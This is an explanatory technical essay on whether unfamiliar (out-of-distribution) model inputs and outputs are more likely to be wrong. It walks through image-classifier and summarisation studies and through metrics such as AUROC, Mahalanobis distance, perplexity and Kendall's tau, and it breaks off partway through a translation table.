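# Are unfamiliar model outputs more likely to be wrong than familiar ones?

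## What counts as unfamiliar, what counts as wrong, and how the link is measured

People who rely on AI models often receive more outputs than they can check. In software, according to *Level Up! AI-Driven Challenges and Adaptations to Code Review Practices* (2026), AI-assisted authoring has raised the number of proposed code changes beyond what human reviewers can handle, which can lead to fatigue and to shallow or skipped review. If a reviewer has time to check only 1,000 of 10,000 outputs, a random selection would find errors only at their average rate, so the reviewer wants a sign of which outputs are more likely to be wrong. One common choice is novelty, which means checking the outputs that look unlike anything seen before and letting the ordinary ones through.

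The argument that novelty signals error rests on how models learn. Training adjusts a model until its outputs match a set of examples, which leave it little room to go wrong where they are dense but hardly constrain it where they are sparse. *Out-Of-Distribution Detection Is Not All You Need* (Guérin, Delmas and colleagues, 2022) describes this as the rationale for a research field, although it goes on to criticise that rationale. The paper also gives an example that fits it well. A network that sorts small photographs into ten classes, such as cat, ship and truck, labelled 93.7% of ordinary test images correctly. As the brightness of the same images was raised in three steps, accuracy fell to 80.4%, then 55.2%, then 37.9%.

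Researchers usually call unfamiliar data out-of-distribution (OOD), meaning that it comes from a different source than the training data. *A Unified Survey on Anomaly, Novelty, Open-Set, and Out-of-Distribution Detection* (2021) traces the phrase "out-of-distribution detection" to Hendrycks and Gimpel's *A Baseline for Detecting Misclassified and Out-of-Distribution Examples in Neural Networks* (2016). That paper also helped tie novelty to error by using one number to detect both. A classifier typically ends in a softmax, a step that turns raw scores into probabilities that add up to 1. Hendrycks and Gimpel took the largest of these probabilities and treated a low value as a sign that the classifier had mislabelled an ordinary test image or that the image came from a different source. On CIFAR-10, a collection of small photographs, a random correctly labelled image had a higher value than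 a random mislabelled one 93% of the time. A random test image had a higher value than a random picture from a separate collection of scenes 95% of the time.

An experiment later in the same paper suggests that unfamiliarity and error are different problems, even though one number can detect both. Hendrycks and Gimpel mixed speech recordings with noise from places such as airports, restaurants and trains. For one network, which processed whole recordings, the noise more than doubled the distance between the predicted and the true sequence of speech sounds. For another, which classified short slices of sound, the error rate barely moved, from 29.69% to 30.43%. A separate detector, trained to recognise abnormal sound, could still tell the noisy recordings from the clean ones almost perfectly. The recordings were equally unfamiliar in both cases, but how much this affected accuracy depended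 on the network.

Ten years on, most researchers still study the two problems separately, as *From Misclassifications to Outliers* (Li, Sha and colleagues, 2026) points out. The paper suggests using two scores, one for whether the input is of the familiar kind and one for whether the label is likely to be right, and accepting a prediction only if each score passes its own threshold. With the best possible thresholds, this can never do worse than either score alone, since setting one threshold low enough leaves only the other score in effect. The gains were clear when the foreign images looked very different from the training images and marginal when they looked similar.

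### Strange inputs, strange outputs and unsure models

An output can seem suspect because the question was strange, because the answer looks strange, or because the model gave the answer a low probability. These often occur together, so people confuse them, but each also occurs alone.

*Out-of-Distribution Detection Methods Answer the Wrong Questions* (Li, Lu and colleagues, 2025) gives examples in which an image classifier's confidence is a poor guide to whether an image is unfamiliar. A network trained only on cats and dogs may label an aeroplane with high confidence if the aeroplane shares the features that distinguish cats from dogs. Networks trained on ImageNet, a large collection of labelled photographs, were as confident about pictures of striped textures, which belonged to none of their classes, as about ordinary photographs. Ordinary ImageNet photographs that contained several objects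 produced unusually low confidence because more than one label fit them. Distance from the training data is not a safe substitute for confidence either. When the researchers trained a network on aeroplanes, cats and trucks and then showed it dogs, a distance score separated the dogs from the familiar images barely better than chance, because the training had not required the network to tell cats from dogs.

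With generated text, one can measure the novelty of both the input and the output. Ren, Luo and colleagues (2022), in *Out-of-Distribution Detection and Selective Generation for Conditional Language Models*, compute a separate score for each. Their summarising model was trained on BBC articles, and when given unfamiliar articles from CNN, it commonly produced the stock phrase "All images are copyrighted" instead of a summary. Whether a score would flag that phrase as unfamiliar depends on the text it is compared with, because the phrase is common on web pages but probably less so in BBC summaries.

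*Deep Neural Networks Tend To Extrapolate Predictably* (Kang, Setlur and colleagues, 2023) partly explains why a strange question can get an ordinary-looking answer. It found that across eight datasets of images and text, as inputs moved further from the training data, neural networks' predictions drifted towards a single constant value, close to the best guess one could make without seeing the input. Unfamiliar inputs produced weaker signals inside the network, and these shrank further from layer to layer until fixed constants learned in training dominated the output. The pattern has exceptions, including adversarial inputs, which someone has altered on purpose to cause a mistake. In a classifier, the constant is a spread of probability over all the classes, so the drift can be detected as a drop in confidence.

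A language model can give a familiar-looking answer to an unfamiliar question. In *Unfamiliar Finetuning Examples Control How Language Models Hallucinate*, Kang, Wallace and colleagues (2024) gave Llama 2 7B, a small language model, further training on multiple-choice questions with the options A to D. For questions beyond the model's knowledge, they chose examples so that the correct option was B half the time and C the other half. On new questions that the model could answer, it favoured the correct letter. As the questions became less familiar, its predictions moved towards an even split between B and C. It had learned the pattern of answers to unfamiliar questions without learning the answers themselves. When the researchers trained it on trivia questions with the true answer always supplied, it gave specific, wrong answers to unfamiliar questions. When they replaced the answers it could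 not have known with "I don't know", it increasingly gave that reply instead. A request for the life of an obscure person can therefore produce a familiar-looking biography, with the usual kinds of dates and places, in which the facts are wrong.

For the trivia questions in the same study, Kang, Wallace and colleagues measured unfamiliarity by drawing 12 answers from the model before its further training and counting how many were incorrect. That suits their purpose, but using this measure to test whether unfamiliar questions attract more errors would almost guarantee a yes, because errors are part of the definition. A fair test needs a measure of unfamiliarity that doesn't use the correct answers.

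### Wrong outputs, harmful outputs and the four combinations

An output is wrong if it differs from the correct answer or, for a summary or a translation, if it falls short of some standard of quality. It is harmful if someone suffers because of it. Guérin and colleagues treat an "unsafe" prediction as an incorrect one, which is reasonable for a self-driving car or a surgical robot but not for a model that answers questions. A chatbot that gives the wrong date for a minor battle does hardly any damage, while one that gives accurate instructions for making a poison may do a great deal. Errors also vary in how much damage they do. A smoke detector that misses a fire does more than one that mistakes fog for smoke. Unfamiliarity might also be related to harm, but that would need separate evidence, and the usual argument for checking unfamiliar outputs is about error.

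Someone has to choose the line between familiar and unfamiliar outputs. A novelty score measures how much an input or output differs from a reference set, usually the training data or past outputs. An output is unfamiliar if its score is above a chosen threshold and familiar if it is below. A very crude score would count the words in a reply that don't appear in any of last year's replies. With a threshold of three, a reply with five new words is unfamiliar, but the same reply may become familiar if last week's replies are added to the reference set. Guérin and colleagues raise the same difficulty about their brightened photographs. The network still gets four out of five right after the first step of brightening, and they see no principled way to decide whether those images count as OOD. A claim that unfamiliar outputs are more often wrong therefore means little unless the reference set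 and threshold are known.

Once the threshold is in place, every output falls into one of four groups. An invented batch of 100 outputs may help:

| | Right | Wrong | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfamiliar | 6 (harmless novelty) | 4 | 10 |
| Familiar | 81 | 9 (familiar errors) | 90 |

When novelty is harmless, a reviewer spends time checking it and finds no error. *Latent space analysis and generalization to out-of-distribution data* (2025) gives an example with radar images. The detector marked most images in one set as outliers, yet the classifier was still highly accurate on them. It was less accurate on a second set, which contained fewer outliers. But some kinds of novelty cannot be harmless. If a classifier has no label for the animal in a photograph, any label it gives will be wrong.

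Familiar errors are more worrying than unfamiliar ones because a reviewer who follows the novelty score never sees them. They can arise even where the training data was adequate. *Out-of-Distribution Detection for Safety Assurance of AI and Autonomous Systems* (2025) gives the example of a model that never learned one traffic sign because its developers tuned it for the best overall result. More data of the same kind would not make that sign look unfamiliar.

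The belief that novelty signals error now comes apart into three questions:

- Do unfamiliar outputs have a higher error rate than familiar ones? In the invented batch they do, 4 in 10 against 9 in 90, or 40% against 10%.
- Are most of the errors unfamiliar? Here they are not. Only 4 of the 13 errors are, or 31%.
- Can the novelty score rank the outputs that all look familiar, so that the 9 wrong ones come near the top of the 90? The counts leave this open, since the answer depends on the individual scores.

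The answer to the error-rate question can be yes even if the answers to the other two are no. In the batch, unfamiliar outputs are wrong four times as often as familiar ones, but more than two thirds of the errors are in familiar outputs because the batch contains far more familiar outputs. How much this matters in practice depends on the review budget, which is the number of outputs experts can check in a given period.

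### The scores and the measures

Two scores recur in the research. Perplexity measures how improbable the model itself found a text. Language models produce text in tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and give each possible next token a probability. For an output of $T$ tokens with probabilities $p_1, \dots, p_T$,

$$\text{perplexity} = \exp\left(-\frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T}\log p_t\right).$$

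If a two-token answer has probabilities 0.5 and 0.125, the perplexity is 4, as if the model had chosen each token from four equally likely options. Low perplexity means that the model was confident token by token. We have to test whether perplexity also measures novelty.

Mahalanobis distance compares an output with a cloud of reference points. Ren and colleagues obtain the points by averaging the numbers that the model computes internally for each token, which gives one long list of numbers, a vector, per text. From the vectors of the training texts they compute the centre $\mu$ of the cloud and a matrix $\Sigma$ that records how widely the cloud spreads in each direction. The squared distance of a new vector $x$ is then

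$$D^2(x) = (x-\mu)^\top \Sigma^{-1} (x-\mu).$$

In one dimension, if the reference values have a mean of 0 and a standard deviation of 2, a new value of 6 lies three standard deviations from the mean, and its squared distance is $6^2/2^2 = 9$. If the standard deviation were 6, the squared distance would be 1. Many papers omit the square root and call the squared figure the distance, which makes no difference when only the order matters. Ren and colleagues also use a relative version, which subtracts the distance to a broad background collection of text.

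The simplest measures of how well such a score finds errors are precision and recall. Precision is the share of flagged outputs that are wrong, and recall is the share of wrong outputs that are flagged. If the reviewer flags the unfamiliar outputs in the batch above, precision is their error rate, 4 out of 10, and recall is the share of all errors found among them, 4 out of 13.

Both change with the threshold. AUROC, the area under the receiver operating characteristic curve, doesn't require choosing one. It is the chance that a random wrong output has a higher score than a random right one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. Suppose two wrong outputs have novelty scores of 9 and 4, and two right ones have scores of 5 and 1. The wrong output has the higher score in three of the four possible pairs, so the AUROC is 0.75. In much of the OOD literature, AUROC measures how well a score separates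 foreign data from familiar data, and a high value there doesn't show that the score detects errors. AUROC can also make a score look better than it is when errors are rare. Hendrycks and Gimpel reached an AUROC of 0.97 for detecting errors on handwritten digits, of which their classifier mislabelled only 1.69%. The area under the corresponding precision-recall curve, which summarises precision over all thresholds, was 0.48. That is far better than chance, but many of the flagged digits would have been labelled correctly.

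Summaries and translations are seldom simply right or wrong, and for graded quality researchers often use the prediction-rejection ratio (PRR). *How Reliable are AMR Parser Outputs?* (2026) sets out the calculation. One sorts the outputs by score, removes the highest-scoring ones first, and records the average quality of those that remain as the rejected share grows. This traces a curve. One then compares the area under it with the area for rejection in random order and the area for an oracle that always removes the worst output first:

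$$\text{PRR} = \frac{A_{\text{score}} - A_{\text{random}}}{A_{\text{oracle}} - A_{\text{random}}}.$$

If the area is 0.75 for the score, 0.70 for random order and 0.90 for the oracle, the PRR is 0.05 divided by 0.20, or 0.25, so the score achieves a quarter of the possible gain over random order. A PRR of zero means that the score does no better than random rejection, and a negative value means that it removes good outputs before bad ones. Some researchers count only part of the curve, so PRR figures from different papers are not always comparable. *Efficient Hallucination Detection for LLMs Using Uncertainty-Aware Attention Heads* (2025), for example, stops at 50% rejection, on the ground that rejecting more than half of a model's outputs is rarely practical.

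Kendall's τ measures how far two orderings of the same items agree. It is the number of pairs on which the orderings agree minus the number on which they disagree, divided by the total number of pairs, and it runs from -1 for complete reversal to 1 for complete agreement. Suppose four summaries have quality grades of 5, 4, 2 and 1 and novelty scores of 2, 1, 8 and 7, and count a pair as agreeing when the better summary is the less novel one. Four of the six pairs agree and two disagree, so τ is 2 divided by 6, or 0.33. This modest positive value comes entirely from the difference between the two familiar summaries and the two unfamiliar ones, because within each group the better summary is the more novel one. AUROC and PRR can also hide poor ranking within groups, so a test of whether novelty can rank familiar outputs has to leave out the unfamiliar ones.

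## Image classifiers given a perfect detector of unfamiliar images

Image classifiers allow an unusually clear test of whether novelty is a sign of error. Each photograph in a standard collection comes with a correct label, so there is little dispute about which predictions are wrong. Researchers also know which images are unfamiliar, because they can assemble those images themselves. Only the input can be novel, because a network with ten labels always returns one of the ten.

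A novelty score can miss an error because it fails to recognise that an image is unfamiliar, or because the classifier got a familiar image wrong. To isolate the second cause, Guérin and colleagues simulated a detector that always tells familiar images from unfamiliar ones. They had put the test sets together, so they knew which set each image came from. They flagged every image from the unfamiliar set, passed every image from the ordinary test set, and counted how many of the classifier's errors were among the flagged images.

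### Fifty-four tests

The researchers started from three collections of small images. CIFAR-10 has ten classes, CIFAR-100 has a hundred, and SVHN consists of photographed house numbers. They paired the ordinary test images of each collection with nine unfamiliar sets. Three sets contained new classes, such as house numbers shown to a network that had learned animals and vehicles. Three contained the ordinary test images after brightening, blurring or pixelation. The last three contained test images with adversarial changes, which standard attack programs compute to make a network fail. That gave 27 unfamiliar sets and, with two network designs, 54 scenarios.

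When the unfamiliar images came from new classes, the perfect detector caught a median of less than 93% of errors. In most of these scenarios, then, more than 7% of the errors were on ordinary test images, which the detector had correctly labeled as familiar. It caught an even smaller share of errors when the unfamiliar images were altered or adversarial.

The brightened photographs described earlier show why. The network labelled 93.7% of the originals correctly, and 80.4% after the first step of brightening. With 1,000 images of each kind, it would make 63 errors on the originals and 196 on the brightened ones. A perfect detector would flag every brightened image, so it would catch 196 of the 259 errors, or 76%, but it would also flag 804 images that the network had labelled correctly. The brightness tests among the 54 scenarios used the second step, at which accuracy was 55.2%. There the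 detector would catch 88% of the errors, and 55% of its flags would still be on correctly labelled images. A milder change causes fewer errors while the errors on the originals remain, so the detector catches a smaller share of the total.

Networks make errors even on the most familiar images, the ones they were trained on. One network in the study mislabelled 127 of its 50,000 training images. A detector fitted to the whole training set therefore counts these known failures as safe. Guérin and colleagues left out the images the network got wrong when they fitted Outside-the-Box, a detector that draws boxes around the network's internal values for the training images and flags whatever falls outside. Averaged over the 54 scenarios, recall of errors rose from 0.75 to 0.77, a small but statistically clear gain, while precision stayed at 0.68.

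The researchers also compared six real detectors on how well they found unfamiliar images and how well they found errors. Two of them, Mahalanobis distance and Outside-the-Box, used the network's internal values. The other four used its final scores, and the simplest of these was confidence, the largest softmax probability. Outside-the-Box clearly had the highest recall for errors, but not for unfamiliar images, so a team that chose a detector by how well it finds unfamiliar images could pick the wrong one for finding errors. Most of these detectors would probably do worse in real use, because the researchers set the threshold for all but Outside-the-Box to give the best balance of precision and recall, which requires already having the answers.

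### How the test mix flatters the detector

The figure of 93% of errors caught depends on how many unfamiliar images the test contains. Test sets like these often have about as many unfamiliar images as familiar ones, but a classifier in daily use may rarely receive images from a new class.

An illustration with invented traffic shows how much this matters. Suppose that a classifier labels 94% of familiar images correctly and that every unfamiliar image belongs to a new class, so that its label is always wrong. If 10,000 images are half familiar and half unfamiliar, there are 5,000 unfamiliar errors and 300 familiar ones, and a perfect detector catches 5,000 of 5,300, or 94%. If only 1% of the images belong to new classes, there are 100 unfamiliar errors, while 6% of the other 9,900 images are familiar errors, which makes 594. The detector then catches

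$$\frac{100}{100 + 594} \approx 14\%.$$

| New-class images in 10,000 | Unfamiliar errors | Familiar errors | Share of errors caught |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5,000 | 5,000 | 300 | 94% |
| 1,000 | 1,000 | 540 | 65% |
| 500 | 500 | 570 | 47% |
| 100 | 100 | 594 | 14% |
| 10 | 10 | 599 | 2% |

Every row uses the same classifier and detector, so the error rate is always 100% on unfamiliar images and 6% on familiar ones. But unfamiliar images account for most of the errors only if new classes make up more than about 5.7% of the traffic.

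The share of errors that a perfect detector would catch also depends on the classifier's accuracy. In *A Call to Reflect on Evaluation Practices for Failure Detection*, Jaeger, Lüth and colleagues (2022) tested a vision transformer, a newer network design, that labelled 98.76% of CIFAR-10 test images correctly. If new classes made up 1% of traffic, a perfect detector would catch 45% of that network's errors, because the network makes so few errors on familiar images. Errors on familiar images are still common in harder tasks. The most accurate ImageNet classifier that Li, Sha and colleagues trained for their 2026 study was right 88.49% of the time, so a perfect detector would catch 8% of its errors with the same share of new classes. Some of its errors on familiar images are debatable, since more than one label may fit an ImageNet photograph.

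Jaeger and colleagues published their critique in the same month as Guérin and colleagues, and also argued that researchers should judge detectors by the errors they find. Unlike Guérin and colleagues, they propose leaving out the familiar images that the classifier gets wrong when the test is about new classes, because penalising a detector for missing them would blur the comparison. That is sensible for comparing how well detectors spot new classes, but it removes the 594 familiar errors from a reviewer's calculation, so the perfect detector appears to catch every error.

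### Why confidence and distance are not measures of novelty

Li, Lu and colleagues argue that the usual detectors of unfamiliar images cannot become perfect, because they measure something other than whether an image comes from a different source than the training images. Confidence measures whether the network is unsure which of its labels applies. Feature distance, such as Mahalanobis distance, measures whether the image produces unusual values inside the network.

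The gap is large in practice. Across 14 networks trained on ImageNet, the researchers set a threshold for each of several confidence-like scores so that 95% of familiar images passed. On average, more than 60% of unfamiliar images passed too.

The researchers trained a simple classifier on labelled examples of both familiar and unfamiliar images, using only the network's internal values, to find out how much of the problem lies in the distance formula and how much in the network. A real detector would not have such examples in advance. Even with them, the classifier could not fully separate familiar from unfamiliar images in the harder sets, which means some of the differences were missing from the network's internal values. The remaining error was above 5% even for a very large network pretrained on images from across the internet. Much of the rest of the gap came from irrelevant features.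 Using the unfamiliar images to select the most useful directions in the network's internal values raised the AUROC of Mahalanobis distance by more than 10 points on average. But the best directions for one unfamiliar set made detection worse on others, so nobody can choose them without knowing what kind of unfamiliar image to expect.

In *Decodable but Not Detectable*, Balachandran (2026) found a similar gap in 19 more settings and a reason to distrust some very bad results. On one collection of scanned documents, a detector had an AUROC of 0.326, far worse than guessing. The test treated memos as unfamiliar, although the network had trained on memos and the detector's reference set contained them. After Balachandran removed them from both, the AUROC was 0.911.

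The common remedies have drawbacks. One is to train the network to be unsure about unrelated images. Li, Lu and colleagues found that this improved the detection of most new classes but cut accuracy on altered versions of familiar images by more than 10%. Another remedy is to add a label for "anything else". They trained a network to recognise keyboards and porcupines, with cups and skyscrapers as its examples of other things. It could then place bottles and cans in the extra class, but it had trouble with hamsters and mice, which are more similar to porcupines.

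For someone looking for errors, though, it may help that confidence does not measure novelty. A network can have low confidence on an ordinary photograph because it contains several objects. A novelty detector should not flag that photograph, but a reviewer would want to see it because the network is more likely to have mislabeled it.

### Which scores find errors

Tests by Jaeger and colleagues support this. They compared confidence with more elaborate scores on animal photographs, tissue slides and several standard image collections. Plain confidence, or confidence averaged over repeated runs with parts of the network switched off, was the best or close to the best score on familiar images and on every kind of unfamiliar image except new classes. Novelty scores did best when the new classes were very different from the familiar ones, such as house numbers shown to a network trained on objects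 and animals. They lost most of that advantage when the new classes were closer to the training data.

Jaeger and colleagues measured the error rate among accepted predictions, averaged over all thresholds, for a vision transformer trained on CIFAR-100. When the test included unfamiliar varieties of familiar classes, the rate was 7.0% using confidence to decide which predictions to accept and 15.8% using Mahalanobis distance. When it included new classes from CIFAR-10, distance was slightly better, with a rate of 21.9% compared with 23.8% for confidence.

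The pattern also holds for more recent networks. *A Canary in the Neural Mine* (Shin and Kim, 2026) tested 20 scores on 77 sets of altered, redrawn or unusually difficult ImageNet pictures. Each set contained pictures of one kind, so a score could do well only by separating right from wrong predictions among images that were unfamiliar in much the same way. On one vision transformer, confidence had an average AUROC of 0.85 and Mahalanobis distance had 0.42. A value below 0.5 means that mislabelled images tended to lie closer to the training data than correctly labelled ones. The result depends heavily on the network. On ConvNeXt, a different design, Mahalanobis distance reached 0.81, still behind confidence at 0.85.

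Results on video are similar. In *Adaptive Confidence Regularization for Multimodal Failure Detection*, Liu, Dong and colleagues (2026) used networks that recognise human actions from video and a record of the motion between frames. Two popular novelty scores were clearly worse than confidence at finding errors on three of four datasets, and about level with it on the fourth.

Shin and Kim attribute the weakness of distance scores to their overlap with the network's confidence. A distance score largely measures how clearly an image belongs to one class rather than another, which confidence already reflects. To capture what confidence leaves out, they built a score that measures how unusual an image is for the class the network assigned it, rather than for the whole training set. Combining this score with confidence almost never did worse than confidence alone, but the gains were small, from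 0.8537 to 0.8545 on the vision transformer and from 0.8318 to 0.8406 on a weaker network. The combined score cannot find errors in which the image looks typical of the wrong class, because neither confidence nor distance then indicates a problem.

### Scoring both kinds of failure together

If confidence is better at finding errors on familiar images and novelty scores are better at finding images from distant new classes, a system can use both, as the two-threshold method of Li, Sha and colleagues does. In newer tests, they mixed familiar images with images from new classes and counted an accepted prediction as wrong if the label was incorrect or the image belonged to a new class. With a large vision transformer trained on ImageNet, an average of 16.8% of accepted predictions were wrong when the system used confidence alone and the new classes resembled the familiar ones. Adding a novelty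 score called ReAct reduced this to 14.6%. For very different classes, it reduced the average from 4.8% to 3.9%.

These averages assume the best pair of thresholds at every level of strictness, but a real system would have to guess them. In a separate test, the researchers chose thresholds with one set of new classes and applied them to a second set. The combined method scored 26.0 on a 100-point scale that balances precision and recall, against 24.9 for the novelty score alone and 24.4 for confidence alone. It would have scored 31.9 with thresholds chosen on the second set, so poor thresholds lowered the result by more than combining the two scores raised it. The test mix also remains a problem, since one of the ImageNet new-class sets had 49,000 images, about as many as ImageNet's own evaluation set.

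Guérin has since moved towards a combination too. In *Unifying Runtime Monitoring Approaches for Safety-Critical Machine Learning* (2026), written with Dario, Chenevier and colleagues, he still describes novelty detection as at best "a rough proxy" for finding a model's errors, but includes it alongside two other checks. For an aircraft system that finds the runway in camera images, one check would test whether the weather and the approach are within the conditions engineers designed the system for. Another would look for images unlike the training data, and a third for signs that the model itself is failing.

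### What a fixed list of labels guarantees

A perfect detector of new classes would be well worth having, even though in the illustration with 1% new-class images it would find only 14% of the errors and miss the other 594. A classifier with a fixed list of labels is always wrong about an image from a new class, so every correct flag finds an error. A reviewer who checks the 100 flagged images finds 100 errors, while one who checks 100 images at random finds about seven. Better training on the existing classes would not remove the new-class errors, because the right label is not on the list.

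An error is guaranteed here because the correct label is missing from the list, not because the image is unfamiliar. Brightened photographs are unfamiliar too, but the correct label is still available, and the network often chooses it. A language model that writes free text also has good answers available. If someone asks it about an animal that appears nowhere in its training data, it can reason from the details in the question, describe the animal without naming it, or say that it doesn't recognise it, and any of these may be a good answer. An error is guaranteed again if the model has to choose from a fixed list that lacks the right option, for example when it sorts customer complaints into five categories and a complaint of a sixth kind arrives. When the model writes free text, an unfamiliar question makes an error possible but not certain, and we have to measure how often errors occur.

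## Summaries and translations of familiar and unfamiliar texts

Ren and colleagues published an early measurement of this kind in 2022, when summarisers and translators were often small models trained for a single task. They tested whether a novelty score could separate unfamiliar texts from familiar ones, and whether texts with high scores received worse summaries and translations. The score separated the texts very well, but how well it predicted quality depended on whether the test mixed texts from several sources or used texts from only one.

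The summariser was PEGASUS, a Google model that the researchers trained further on BBC news articles and their summaries, which were typically one sentence long. They then gave it other texts, including CNN and Daily Mail news articles, Reddit stories and chat conversations. Crowdworkers in the United States rated 100 summaries from each of these sources, and 100 summaries of BBC articles that were not in the model's training data. Three people rated each summary from 1 to 5 for how informative, faithful and fluent it was, and the researchers used the median rating.

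### Relative Mahalanobis distance, step by step

PEGASUS has an encoder that reads the article and a decoder that writes the summary. The input vector is the average of the encoder's numbers over the article, and the output vector is the average of the decoder's numbers over the summary.

The researchers computed these vectors for 10,000 BBC training articles and their published summaries. They fitted one Gaussian, a bell-shaped distribution, to the input vectors and another to the output vectors. They then fitted a background pair in the same way, using 10,000 pages from C4, a broad collection of web text. Web pages don't come with summaries, so the model wrote them. The background Gaussian for outputs therefore covers the kinds of poor summary that the model tends to write when a text is unlike its training data.

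Every new text now has two squared Mahalanobis distances, one from the BBC cloud and one from the web cloud, and the relative distance is the difference between them:

$$\text{RMD}(x) = D^2_{\text{BBC}}(x) - D^2_{\text{web}}(x).$$

A negative relative distance means that the text is more like the BBC than like the web in general, and a high positive one means that it is unfamiliar. Suppose one article has squared distances of 900 from the BBC cloud and 950 from the web cloud, and another has 700 and 640. The first article is less familiar by plain Mahalanobis distance. But it is even further from ordinary web text, perhaps because it consists mostly of sports results, so its relative distance is −50, while the second article's is 60. Subtracting the web distance removes much of what would make a text unusual in any collection and leaves what makes it unlike the BBC in particular.

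### Foreign texts are easy to detect and often get worse summaries

The output score separated CNN and Daily Mail articles from BBC articles with an AUROC of 0.958, and Reddit stories from BBC articles with 0.998. The input score was weaker on the CNN and Daily Mail articles, at 0.828, though the subtraction had raised it from 0.651. Perplexity had an AUROC of 0.424 on the same articles, which is worse than chance, so the model was, if anything, slightly more confident in its summaries of them than in its summaries of BBC articles.

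Unfamiliar texts also received worse summaries. The average rating was about 3.5 for BBC articles, 3.1 for CNN and the Daily Mail, 2.3 for Reddit and 1.9 for chats. The drop from the BBC to CNN and the Daily Mail is small given how easily the score separates them, so a text can evidently be easy to detect as unfamiliar without being much harder to summarise.

ROUGE-1, an automatic measure that counts the words a summary shares with a reference summary, made that drop look far larger. It fell from 0.474 to 0.226. But the reference summaries for CNN and the Daily Mail have several sentences, while the model had learned to write one, so it lost points for style as well as for mistakes. Measuring quality by similarity to a reference can exaggerate the link between unfamiliarity and error, which is why the human ratings matter here.

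The researchers also trained a simple classifier to tell BBC text from web text. It detected CNN and Daily Mail articles better than the relative distance did, with an AUROC of 0.989 on outputs, but it predicted the ratings less well. It gave high scores to both foreign news and chats, whereas the relative distance placed foreign news between BBC text and chats. As with the image detectors, the score that was best at finding unfamiliar items was not the best at finding bad results.

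### The correlation almost disappears among familiar articles

Ren and colleagues used Kendall's τ to compare each score with the human ratings, first within each source and then with all 400 summaries pooled. A positive value means that more novel or less confident summaries tend to have lower ratings.

| Score | BBC (familiar) | CNN/Daily Mail | Reddit | Chats | All pooled |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
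| Input novelty | 0.015 | −0.033 | 0.017 | 0.133 | 0.336 |
| Output novelty | 0.053 | 0.177 | 0.214 | 0.314 | 0.385 |
| Perplexity | 0.256 | 0.186 | 0.081 | 0.068 | 0.300 |
| Consistency check | 0.337 | 0.308 | 0.226 | 0.132 | 0.381 |

Both novelty scores did better than perplexity on the pooled summaries. On the familiar BBC articles alone, the novelty scores were close to useless, while perplexity kept most of its value. Someone who saw only the pooled column would choose output novelty for reviewing summaries, which would be a poor choice if nearly all of those summaries were of BBC articles.

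These figures are rough because each source has only 100 summaries. Two unrelated rankings of 100 items would have a τ above 0.13 or below −0.13 about one time in twenty. The true value for output novelty on BBC articles could therefore be anywhere from slightly negative to nearly 0.2, and the 0.133 for input novelty on chats is only weak evidence of a correlation.

Output novelty does seem somewhat informative within the unfamiliar sources, most clearly on chats. This is probably because the model sometimes breaks down on unfamiliar text and produces something unlike any of its training summaries. For example, in a ranking of the CNN and Daily Mail summaries by output novelty and perplexity together, two of the three examples shown from the worst end consisted of the stock phrase "All images are copyrighted", and both had the lowest possible rating. One was supposed to summarise a story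 about a man who jumped into a creek to escape the police. On BBC articles the model probably makes smaller mistakes, such as a wrong name or number, which hardly change the average of the decoder's numbers.

The consistency check in the last row uses a separate model to estimate whether the article supports the summary, so it doesn't measure novelty. It had the highest correlation of the four on BBC articles. The researchers point out that it takes much more computation than their own scores, which need almost none beyond generating the summary.

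### How a score can rank sources but not the texts within them

To see how the pooled figure can be so much higher than the figure for familiar articles, suppose a model summarises four BBC articles and four chats, and people grade the summaries out of 100.

| Source | Novelty score | Quality |
|---|---|---|
| BBC | 1 | 80 |
| BBC | 2 | 60 |
| BBC | 3 | 90 |
| BBC | 4 | 70 |
| Chat | 11 | 30 |
| Chat | 12 | 50 |
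| Chat | 13 | 20 |
| Chat | 14 | 40 |

Among the BBC summaries, the less novel one is better in three of the six pairs and worse in the other three, so τ is zero. It is also zero among the chat summaries. But every BBC summary is less novel and better than every chat summary, which adds 16 pairs. Across all 28 pairs, the less novel summary is better in 22 and worse in 6, so τ is (22 − 6)/28, or 0.57. A score that only detected whether a text was a chat would separate the good summaries from the bad ones just as well here.

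In the real test, about 75% of the pairs (60,000 of 79,800) compared summaries from different sources, and nearly all of the pooled correlation came from differences between sources. If we ignore complications from tied ratings, pairs from the same source contributed only about 0.01 of the 0.336 correlation for input novelty and about 0.05 of the 0.385 correlation for output novelty.

The pooled figure therefore also depends on how many texts come from each source. If the invented model summarised 95 BBC articles and 5 chats with the same pattern, only 475 of the 4,950 pairs would contain one of each, and τ would fall from 0.57 to about 0.1. The four sources in the real test were equally large, but few users' traffic would be split so evenly.

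AUROC has the same weakness. In *Estimating Uncertainty of Omnimodal Large Language Models via External Omnimodal Embeddings*, Ghinassi, La and Ong (2026) tested confidence scores on questions about sound, images and both together. Accuracy ranged from about 40% on the hardest set to over 80% on the easiest, so a confidence score could do well on the pooled questions just by being higher on the easy sets. For both models they tested, the score with the best pooled AUROC was not the best when they averaged the results from the separate sets. They relate this to Simpson's paradox, in which a pattern in combined data weakens or reverses inside each group.

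*Certainty Is Not Just Correctness* (2026) splits the pooled AUROC into two parts. Each pair consists of a right and a wrong attempt by a model, either at the same question or at different ones:

$$\text{AUROC}_{\text{pooled}} = \frac{N_{\text{same}}A_{\text{same}} + N_{\text{diff}}A_{\text{diff}}}{N_{\text{same}} + N_{\text{diff}}}.$$

Here $N$ is the number of pairs of each kind and $A$ is the share of them that the score ranks correctly. For one confidence score, $A$ was 0.801 between questions and only 0.583 within them. About 99% of the pairs were between questions, so the weak result within questions barely lowered the pooled AUROC, which was 0.799.

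### Translations and the legal texts that were not foreign

Ren and colleagues also trained a small model to translate English into French and tested it on 1,000 sentences from each of ten sources. They graded the translations with BLEURT, a model trained to imitate human judgements of translation quality, which usually gives scores between 0 and 1. The contrast was weaker than for summaries. Input novelty had a τ of 0.195 with quality across all sources and 0.147 on held-out familiar sentences. Output novelty had 0.170 and 0.086. Perplexity correlated more strongly with quality in both cases, at 0.286 across all sources and 0.309 on the familiar sentences.

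The gap is smaller partly because the model translated single sentences rather than whole documents, so the sources differed less. The unfamiliar sources were also not reliably the ones it translated badly, as a selection of them shows.

| Source | AUROC for detecting the source (input novelty) | Average quality | τ within source, input novelty | τ within source, perplexity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
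| Held-out familiar text | – | 0.674 | 0.147 | 0.309 |
| Legal texts | 0.389 | 0.781 | 0.197 | 0.389 |
| News from 2014 | 0.798 | 0.731 | 0.091 | 0.337 |
| Medical texts | 0.840 | 0.643 | 0.013 | 0.224 |
| Computing texts | 0.959 | 0.588 | −0.060 | 0.225 |
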